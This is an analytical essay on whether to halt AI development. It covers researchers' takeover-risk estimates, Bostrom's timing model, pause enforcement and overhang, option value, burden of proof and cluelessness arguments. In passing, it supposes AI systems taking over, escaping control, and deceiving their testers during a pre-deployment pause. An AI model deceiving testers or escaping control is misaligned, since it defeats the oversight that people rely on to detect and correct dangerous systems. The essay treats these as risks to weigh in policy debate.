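In the autumn of 2026, several prominent researchers gave numerical estimates of the danger, but they were estimating different dangers. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave at least three figures in November. He gave two in Toronto lectures, described in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026), and a third in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

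Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, published his estimate in a *TIME* essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing Anthropic researcher's.

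| Who | Date | Event | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if developers go as fast as possible | About 50% | Wells |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Misaligned AI prevents normal life within one year, through death, enslavement or other damage | Maybe 20% | Wilkins |
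| Irving | October 2026 | Superintelligent AI kills all humans | About 50% | *Media Monitor* |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Semafor |
| Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% | Tom's Hardware |

Christiano's figures are compatible because they cover different periods and events. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks a takeover would probably kill many people, though it would not necessarily cause extinction. Irving does not claim that 50% is precise, and argues that the basic disagreements about AI safety will remain unsettled until it is too late to change course.

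Everyone in the table spoke out because they were worried, so their figures do not represent the whole field. The figures are also judgments, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to measure. On the invented values, Hinton's 10% would make continuing better on average but less predictable than a halt, while Irving's 50% would make the halt both better on average and more predictable. A 10% annual risk of takeover would grow to 19% over two years and 27% over three.

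### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom measures outcomes in years of life. The simplest model has three inputs. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence also has some probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching now therefore increases life expectancy if

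(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the benefit. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%.

Bostrom holds that halting AI development is not a safe baseline, because people would still die, only later than they would in an AI catastrophe. On his view, even a halt that goes perfectly would lead to deaths that advanced AI might have prevented.

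Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But in the model 2.5% of people die during that year, and they lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points. Waiting is barely worth it. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

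(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which the danger shrinks (0.105 if it falls by a tenth each year). In this case the answer is a risk of 18.6%, which safety research reaches after eight months. The best policy for life expectancy would then be to accept nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

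The table gives the best delay for other starting points.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years in the top right cell of its table, but a LessWrong reader who recomputed the table found that the value should be about 31, which matches the formula.

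Long delays make sense in this model only if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but not useless. If research is fast, the danger soon falls far enough to proceed, and if research is hopeless, waiting gains almost nothing. But someone who accepts Irving's 50% and expects the danger to fall by a tenth each year should still want to wait nine years.

Some results also change a great deal with small changes in the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero in the basic model, but 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. If extra years are worth less to someone who already expects many, the best delay becomes about four years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

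The model also overstates the near-term death rate. About 170,000 people die each day, which amounts to about 0.75% of the world's population each year. The model uses 2.5% because it spreads people's deaths evenly over time, although most people die old. This makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. At 0.75%, the best delay in the eight-month case would be about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people alive now are getting older. Bostrom's general point still holds, since delay still leads to deaths, but the case for launching within months becomes much weaker.

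### Whose lives count

The models assume a person-affecting view, on which only people who already exist matter, so human extinction is no worse than the early deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom left analysis that counts future people for later work. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which did count them, concluded that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The choice between these moral assumptions matters far more than any other input.

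Even a small concern for later generations can justify a much longer delay. The LessWrong reader who corrected Bostrom's table also considered a case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With an eight-month delay, people could expect to live about 1,120 more years on average. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, leaving about a thousand years, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

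Life expectancy is also an average, so it doesn't reflect whether people die separately or together. Ordinary deaths are terrible for those affected, but they are very predictable across humanity, and billions of other people live on. An AI disaster could kill everyone at once. The same reader noted that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, although only the second guarantees survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch would increase life expectancy, and that such an increase does not make the risk acceptable.

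In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the models mostly measure people's well-being and not what they want. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A reader defending Bostrom replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and politicians argue mainly about the living. The reader also cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This suggests that most people are not devoted to distant generations, but it is far from showing that they are indifferent to whether any exist. Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as one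 part of a more plausible position, and does not argue that the view is correct.

The models also leave out fates worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled a superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in servitude with no hope of escape. Counting such fates would make continuing look worse, but a halt could also lead to a tyranny worse than death, so counting them doesn't clearly favour either side.

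### Weak and strong enforcement

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several are political. For instance, people who call for a pause too early might lose credibility, or AI companies might unite against safety researchers. Many of the others depend on how strictly governments enforce the pause.

Weak enforcement invites these failures:

- Displacement: AI work moves underground, to less cooperative states, or into military projects that the rules exempt.
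- Cheating: some parties to an agreement keep developing AI in secret, or countries accuse one another of doing so.
- Overhang: companies stop large training runs, but better chips and algorithms accumulate until the pause ends.

Strong enforcement has its own dangers:

- Totalitarian drift: the apparatus that enforces the pause makes the world less free.
- A permanent ban: governments never lift the pause, and people never receive the benefits of superintelligence.

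A government can reduce the dangers of a leaky pause by inspecting more sites, ending exemptions and bringing in more countries. But each of these measures strengthens the enforcement apparatus and leaves fewer places where AI development could continue if the ban outlasted its purpose, so the pause becomes easier to make permanent.

On the invented values, moving one percentage point of probability from secret racing to success raises the halt's average value by 0.5, because the outcome improves from 40 to 90. Moving one percentage point from success to tyranny lowers it by 0.9. Stricter enforcement is therefore worthwhile only if it removes at least 1.8 percentage points of secret racing for each point of tyranny it adds. Inspecting the largest data centres would probably pass this test easily, since they are the best places to race and few people work there. Searching home computers might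 well fail it. If so, the safest halt on these values would check compliance rather than rely on trust, but would stop short of the strictest enforcement possible.

A LessWrong reader dismissed most of Bostrom's list as straw men. The reader argued that if work moves abroad or signatories cheat, the pause has failed, but that doesn't make acceleration safer. The reader also argued that a successful pause would not leave an overhang, because it would stop progress in chips and algorithms too, and that large data centres are, for now, no harder to control than nuclear material or chemical weapons.

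The reader is right that a failed pause may still be better than none. In the invented example, secret racing is worth more than continuing if p exceeds 60%. But governments can only attempt a pause, so their choice includes the chance that it fails. Defining the pause as successful also means assuming fairly strict enforcement, which brings back the second set of dangers. The reader expected governments to lift the pause once the world agreed either that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. If that required every major power to agree, any one of them could keep the pause in place indefinitely.

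### How an overhang works

An overhang makes the end of a pause dangerous. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years, but researchers keep publishing and factories keep improving their chips. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a training run of the same size becomes nine times as effective. If chips also halve in price every two and a half years, the same budget buys about 1.7 times as many. When the ban ends, a company with an unchanged budget can train a model with roughly 16 times as much effective computing power.

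The first system after a two-year pause might be much more capable than anything safety researchers had tested. Without the pause, developers would probably have reached that capability in several smaller steps, and people would have had those two years to find faults in the intermediate models. Part of the danger is therefore that society would miss that practice.

Governments could avoid much of this jump. If they had frozen chip prices and slowed algorithmic progress to one halving every five years, the factor would be about 1.3 instead of 16. They could also raise the limit on training gradually. Doubling it every three months would spread a sixteenfold increase over a year, although companies would press for a faster schedule and inspectors would have to stay until the end. Overhang is mainly an argument against pausing only training runs, which is the easiest kind of pause to enforce.

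### Keeping the choice open

Supporters of a halt often say that people can build superintelligence later but can't bring humanity back from extinction. This argument relies on what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on when to develop a natural area. Engineers who leave a valley wild this year can still turn it into a reservoir next year, but they can't restore the valley once they have flooded it. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, they may have good reason to wait even if building looks slightly better today.

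A second set of invented values shows how this works for AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI would be disastrous and therefore worth 0. Otherwise it is worth 100 now or 90 in five years. Never building it is worth 50. Building now is worth 80 on average. If five years of research would reveal whether AI is safe, people could wait and then build it only in the good case:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82.

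Waiting is slightly better. But if the research revealed nothing and people built AI anyway after five years, waiting would be worth only 72. A halt therefore has no option value if nobody learns anything during it.

People must also be able to act on what they learn. Suppose the halt might become permanent whatever the research showed, leaving the world at 50. A 6.25% chance of that would reduce the value of waiting to 80, the same as building now, and any higher chance would make waiting worse. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, an earlier discussion of Bostrom's fears, puts the chance that the world prevents AGI indefinitely between 1% and 10%, on the grounds that a worldwide pause would be incredibly hard to achieve and maintain. The chance would be higher in a world that had already agreed on a strict treaty.

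So a halt keeps the choice open only if governments can both lift it and dissolve the body that enforces it. Dissolving that body might be harder than repealing the ban, because governments might find new uses for its trained staff, its intelligence files and any switches it had for disabling chips. The UN Security Council did close its weapons inspectorate for Iraq, but only in 2007, four years after the invasion had ended the inspectors' work there.

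Continuing development can also have option value, because a government that does not halt AI this year can still halt it next year. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the ability to slow AI down later "extremely valuable". This supports building inspection tools now, even if nobody uses them soon. But the option disappears if an AI escapes control, or if so many people have copies of a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw it.

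Bostrom's model of safety testing comes close to the same idea. The decision-maker does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a test each time research has cut the risk by a fifth. They launch earlier if the results are good and later if they are bad. In one of the eight scenarios, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5, and in another it shortened the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. Testing improved the expected result in every scenario, though by less than 4%, partly because Bostrom assumed that the tests would be infrequent and not very sensitive. It would not help leaders who had already decided what to do.

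### A short, late pause or an indefinite, early one

Bostrom favors moving quickly until AGI is within reach and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. The argument for pausing late is that researchers learn most from the actual system. Until it exists, they have to study weaker ones and guess which results will carry over.

In one scenario, safety research reduces the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then by 25% a year for a year, and then by 5% a year for five years. A 1.3-year pause starting when AGI becomes available would nearly halve the risk. Several scenarios assume that research reduces the risk by 5% a year before AGI exists. At that rate, a 1.3-year pause would cut the risk by only about 6%, and researchers would need almost 13 years to nearly halve it.

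This is a large advantage, but it follows from rates Bostrom chose to illustrate the idea. A system that could deceive its testers might offer much less of a "safety windfall" than one that couldn't. A pause that nearly halves a 50% risk also still leaves a 26% chance of disaster, and people who find that unacceptable will want a longer pause even if they accept Bostrom's rates.

A short, late pause avoids many of the dangers of strong enforcement. It could end before a large overhang built up or an inspectorate became entrenched, and the leading developers might manage it with a simple agreement to leave their biggest data centres idle. An indefinite, early halt has to last through changes of government, cheaper training and fading public attention, and it has more time to become permanent.

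A different weakness of the late pause is that somebody has to start it at the right moment. A LessWrong reader compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Developers may not recognise the moment until it has passed, especially if AI systems are doing most of the research. The company in front would also have to stop just when it had the most to lose by stopping. Starting too late could be irreversible, whereas starting too early would mainly lose time and credibility, though by Bostrom's reckoning the delay would also lead to more deaths.

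Christiano proposes something between the two. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Fixing their security would take months, possibly six to 12. Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If the companies later wanted to slow down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. On this argument, a company that keeps going now may lose the ability to pause later.

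Christiano admits that few people share this view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. It could begin without a worldwide inspection body. It would also limit the overhang, since most of that comes from algorithms. But rivals elsewhere could catch up during a pause of six to 12 months, which is longer than any company's lead seems to be.

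It is also unclear whether the proposed pause would come early or late. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If that is roughly right, a pause that began in December 2026 could already be late. If superintelligence is decades away, the same pause would improve safety much less, but a halt of six to 12 months would also do little lasting damage. The end of the pause depends on a condition that outsiders can partly test by hiring people to try to break into the companies' systems.

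## Whether the answer settles where the burden of proof lies

Suppose the critics are right that an enforced halt is the active option. This would matter most if only the active option needed a justification. A burden of proof falls on one side in this way, and that side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A prosecutor who can't prove guilt loses the case, even if the defendant has proved nothing.

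### Two presumptions

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that the burden of proof falls on supporters of a pause because governments do not pause most new technologies. Supporters would have to show clearly that the benefits significantly outweigh the drawbacks. A pause that was probably slightly better than continuing would not meet this standard.

Others place the burden on developers, usually with drug regulation as their model. AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do?* explains that when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews a drug before sale, the manufacturer has to prove it safe, rather than leaving the public to find the harm afterwards. This makes good practical sense because a company knows its own product best, and if critics had to prove the danger, the company would gain by not looking for it.

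Both presumptions have precedents. Companies sold DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos for decades before governments restricted them. Drug makers have to prove that new drugs are safe before selling them, but that requirement came late. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how the government chemist Harvey Wiley began testing food preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers in 1902 and became convinced that manufacturers should have to prove their products were safe. The law Congress passed in 1906 dealt largely with labels. Congress did not require proof that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people.

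This history supports Belrose's view as a description of what governments usually do, but the view is less persuasive as advice. Governments could learn from asbestos deaths and then ban asbestos, but they could not do the same after an AI system had killed everyone.

Each presumption depends on a reference class, the group of past cases used as a guide to a new one. Very few new technologies have threatened humanity, so if AI is classed simply as a new technology, it deserves the benefit of the doubt. But if the class is technologies that leading experts thought might kill everyone, it contains little besides nuclear weapons and some research on dangerous germs. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The fact that most inventions pose no such danger would not have been enough to rule it out.

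The presumptions also depend on different baselines. Belrose's fits a trajectory baseline, on which companies keep building unless somebody stops them. The presumption that puts the burden on developers fits a state baseline, since nobody has yet faced a system more dangerous than today's. Someone who argues that a halt is active, and that its supporters therefore bear the burden, has already chosen the trajectory baseline.

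Opponents of AI restrictions can describe a regulator who withholds permission as either inactive or active. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against requiring proof that models are safe, because slow approval would delay new drugs and better diagnosis. It calls the result "the harm of inaction", whereas Belrose objects to a pause as "heavy-handed government action".

One compromise is to split the burden of proof. Critics would first have to show that a type of AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and developers would then have to show that a particular system would not. This is milder than a halt only if someone knows how to prove a frontier system safe. Otherwise, a law that forbids frontier training without a safety licence would stop the same projects as a moratorium with exceptions for safe systems.

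### The cost of each mistake

A government could set the burden without choosing a baseline by comparing the costs of two mistakes. Let p be the chance that continuing would be disastrous. A halt is then better if

p × cost of wrongly continuing > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly halting.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the government should halt when p is above 50%. If wrongly continuing is ten times as bad as wrongly halting, the threshold falls to about 9%, and in the reverse case it rises to about 91%.

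Courts set their standards of proof roughly according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. A criminal conviction requires strong proof because most people think it much worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, even if the judge may then order someone to tear down a house. The state acts forcefully on both judgments, so the standards can't differ because one is active and the other passive.

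Belrose's other arguments fit this approach better than the presumption does. Belrose expects a pause to harm safety research by confining it to older models. As evidence, Belrose cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and, in Belrose's view, achieved very little. Belrose also insists on judging the pause that governments would really adopt, with loopholes and countries that don't take part, rather than an ideal one. This is fair if supporters of a halt may also judge continued development as careless companies would really carry it out. If Belrose is right about these problems, they count against a pause wherever the burden of proof lies.

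### Simple and complex cluelessness

Comparing downsides is of little use to someone who can't estimate them. Cluelessness means having no adequate reason to judge which of two options has the better total consequences. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of it from a troubling one.

Suppose you help an old lady across the road. You both delay other people by a few seconds. That changes which children some of them conceive, and therefore everything those children do. These effects will probably matter far more than the help did, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value with equal probability, the total is typically around 100 units from zero.

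But you have no reason to expect that helping will lead to better children than walking on. The unknown effects are as likely to favour one choice as the other, so their expected value is zero, and you can decide based on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives no cause for worry.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect one option's distant effects to be better, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. An AI halt looks like such a case. Extra time for safety research is a reason to expect good effects, while an overhang or a shift of research to less careful countries is a reason to expect bad ones. Nobody can assume that these reasons cancel out, as one could with the unknown effects of helping an old lady across the road, because they differ in kind and nothing suggests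 they are equally strong.

### DiGiovanni's example of an AI pause

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on cluelessness, gives the example in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) of someone who wants to know whether working towards an AI pause would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to prepare. It might also come too early for researchers to learn much about dangerous systems, create an overhang, or bind only the developers who care about safety.

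After much thought, this person can't say which case is stronger, but the two don't seem equally strong either. If forced to guess, they would say a pause lowers the risk, but the guess feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni, who credits the story to Nicolas Macé, offers it only as an illustration and is not confident that people should suspend judgment about a real pause.

DiGiovanni represents such a state of mind with a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Under a rule called maximality, a person should prefer one option on the basis of its consequences only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. For example, in the earlier comparison of risks, which used invented values, a halt was worth 80.5 on average and continuing was worth 100 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of an AI disaster.

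| Range of p that seems reasonable | Value of continuing | Value of a halt | Verdict under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 90 to 99 | 80.5 | Continue |
| 5% to 40% | 60 to 95 | 80.5 | Neither is better |
| 25% to 60% | 40 to 75 | 80.5 | Halt |

In the middle row, someone could use the midpoint, 22.5%, which gives continuing a value of 77.5, and choose the halt. DiGiovanni would call this arbitrary unless there was a reason to favour the midpoint over the other figures.

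This state differs from thinking the options exactly equal. About 34,000 people had signed the 2023 open letter for a pause. Suppose that number rose to 40,000 and you gave the signers' opinion a little weight. If you had thought a pause equally likely to help or harm, the extra signatures would lead you to favour it. But if they only raised the range in the middle row to 6–41%, neither option would be better yet.

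Ordinary choices suggest that two cases can differ in strength without either being stronger, though some people find this position incoherent. A student may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for doctors would make medicine the better choice, but the student would still be unable to rank them.

### The general argument

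*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the wider argument in three premises. The argument concerns impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant those people are in space or time.

1. To prefer an option on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
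3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic reason to prefer one action to another. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, supports the third and boldest premise by arguing that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter.

One objection is that skilled forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance, although they too can't list everything that might happen. DiGiovanni replies that this record is little evidence of how present choices would affect a civilisation that already has superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable for events thousands of years away, but weaker for the next ten years, when many of the disputed effects of a halt would occur.

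The argument therefore matters less to someone with narrower concerns. DiGiovanni accepts that people can make sound judgments about local goals, such as avoiding injury by not walking blindly into a road. A parent who mainly wants their children to survive the next decade may find a halt hard to judge, but doesn't have to add up its effects on the whole future of the universe.

The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition in August 2026 for criticisms of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays, but that the judges awarded nothing from a special fund of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni, who made the argument, was one of the three judges, so the result is better evidence that DiGiovanni remains convinced than that the critics failed.

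### What follows if the options are incomparable

If halting and continuing AI development are incomparable, neither is better than the other. A critic of a halt might argue against imposing one because nobody can tell whether it would make the world better. A supporter could just as easily argue that companies should not build superintelligence because nobody can tell what it would do. Both would be assuming a preference for their own default, which cluelessness does not justify.

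DiGiovanni agrees, and denies having claimed that "we should default to inaction". In his view, impartial altruism gives no reason to favour an intervention over inaction, or the reverse. Even waiting for more research is an option that people would have to compare with the others.

### The agent that never acted

*The Learning Trap*, a July 2026 competition entry, uses simulations to show what can happen when an agent treats inaction as the default anyway. According to a note at the end, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the code, while the person who submitted it chose the line of criticism and reproduced the results.

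In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it can try one of ten interventions, about half of them harmful, or take a safe option worth zero. Trying an intervention gives the agent an imprecise reading of its value. The essay compares four agents over 300 runs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Uses a single set of probabilities and updates it | About 661 |
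| Free-picker | Uses a range of probabilities and picks at random among options that no other option beats | About 670 |
| Defaulter | Uses the same range but takes the safe option unless an intervention is better across the whole range | 0 |
| Random | Picks any intervention | Near 0 |

The small gap between the first two is noise. The defaulter never acted in any run because its initial estimate of each intervention's value ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, so none was certain to beat zero. With the essay's settings, a single trial would have narrowed that range from 3 points wide to 2.4, and 16 trials would have narrowed it to 0.6. The free-picker began with 11 acceptable options and ended with one.

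A second simulation supports DiGiovanni. When an agent makes one choice and never learns the result, acting on a precise best guess does no better than tossing a coin.

In the third model, an agent chooses between staying in a familiar place, where it earns 1 point a turn, and entering an unfamiliar one. If the new place is good, the agent earns 2 points a turn there. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 points once and then goes home. Entering is better if the chance that the place is good exceeds 34% over 100 turns, or 9% over 500. An agent with 500 turns should therefore enter even if it can only narrow that chance to between 15% and 90%.

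DiGiovanni objected in the comments that he had never proposed inaction as a default, and that someone without impartial reasons can still choose on other grounds. He added that learning about some new considerations is much easier than learning about all those that could reverse the verdict. He also argued that nobody knows how many turns are left, so nobody can be sure that the benefits of exploring will arrive in time to outweigh its harms. The person who submitted the essay accepted that DiGiovanni did not strongly favour inaction, but still thought that acting usually teaches people enough to be worthwhile.

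A more basic difficulty for an AI halt is that none of the simulations includes an irreversible catastrophe. The agent can abandon a harmful intervention on the next turn, and can go home from a bad place. Suppose instead that the agent earns nothing after entering a bad place. Over T turns, staying is worth T, and entering is worth 2T if the place is good and nothing if it is bad. Entering is then better only if the place is more than 50% likely to be good, however many turns there are. The range from 15% to 90% includes that threshold, so the options become incomparable again.

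It is also unclear which side the defaulter resembles. People learn about AI by continuing to build it, but a trial pause would teach them whether inspections work and whether governments lift a pause on time. A government behaves like the defaulter if it refuses to try even a six-month pause until somebody proves it beneficial, or refuses to allow a harmless model until somebody proves it safe. Like option value, exploration is a reason to choose the experiment that people can still undo, which may be a pause with an expiry date.

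### Rules against coercion

People who can't compare total consequences can still follow moral rules. DiGiovanni suggests these rules should carry more weight when nobody has good reason to expect a very large benefit from breaking them. Someone who believes governments should not coerce people, and who has no idea whether a halt would improve the future, therefore has a reason to oppose it. This may be the best argument critics can draw from cluelessness.

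But the rule forbids threats and force, not activity in general. It allows a company to stop voluntarily, and it would count against a government that kept development going by forcing engineers to work on AI. Another widely held rule forbids imposing grave risks on others without their consent, and it may count against the developers. The distinction between doing and allowing harm comes closer to giving inaction moral weight, but it depends on who causes the harm, and that could also be the developers.

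Relying on moral rules may not avoid cluelessness either. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) quotes a judge's worry that any plausible moral view must sometimes weigh consequences, for example by favouring saving two drowning children over saving one. Most people who object to coercion would still permit it to prevent a large enough disaster, so they need to estimate roughly how likely the disaster is. They can consider only effects on people now alive, which are easier to foresee. Otherwise they would need an absolute rule against coercion, which would also forbid quarantining someone with a deadly infection.

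### The worst case

Another way to choose without probabilities is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026), another competition entry, recommends this and gives the example of a sick person deciding whether to take medicine. The worst outcome of taking it is a long and painful stay in hospital, and the worst outcome of refusing it is death. The rule favours treatment here, so it does not always favour inaction.

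The essay then applies the rule to DiGiovanni's pause example and finds that pausing and not pausing tie. Without a pause, developers might release a misaligned system before anyone noticed the fault. During a pause, reckless developers might build such a system anyway, and careful developers might release all their accumulated work at once when it ended. The essay suggests looking next at how far practical measures could improve each worst case, but leaves that to people who know the industry.

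One would expect a tie, because almost any policy could conceivably end in extinction. The rule treats a 1% chance of disaster the same as a 50% chance, so a halt that prevented most but not all AI disasters would rank no higher for doing so.

DiGiovanni mentions minimax regret as a possible alternative. This rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a person gets and what they could have got. On the same invented values, with a halt worth 80.5 either way, the largest regret is 80.5 from continuing (if AI turns out disastrous) and 19.5 from halting (if it turns out safe), so the rule selects the halt. It would select continuing if the halt were worth less than 50. Relabelling the halt as inaction changes neither calculation.

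### Setting aside the unknown effects

A person could also ignore the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest, a method called bracketing. DiGiovanni thinks that people who accept bracketing should arguably concentrate on near-term problems, because they are most clueless about the far future. One of the competition's joint second-prize essays defended a version of bracketing.

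Whether bracketing favours a halt depends on what a person sets aside. Two voters might both ignore everything after this century. The first thinks the danger of an AI takeover in the next few years is clear enough to count, and may support a halt because of it. The second finds that danger as uncertain as the distant future and ignores it too. That leaves the second voter mostly with delayed medicines, lost jobs and the cost of inspectors, all of which favour continuing.

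The second voter reaches this result by excluding the main reason for a halt, though they could describe it as leaving things alone. If they also found the benefits of future AI too uncertain to count, they would lose much of the reason for continuing. To defend their choice, both voters would need evidence about AI and enforcement that explains why some near-term effects are clear enough to count and others are not.
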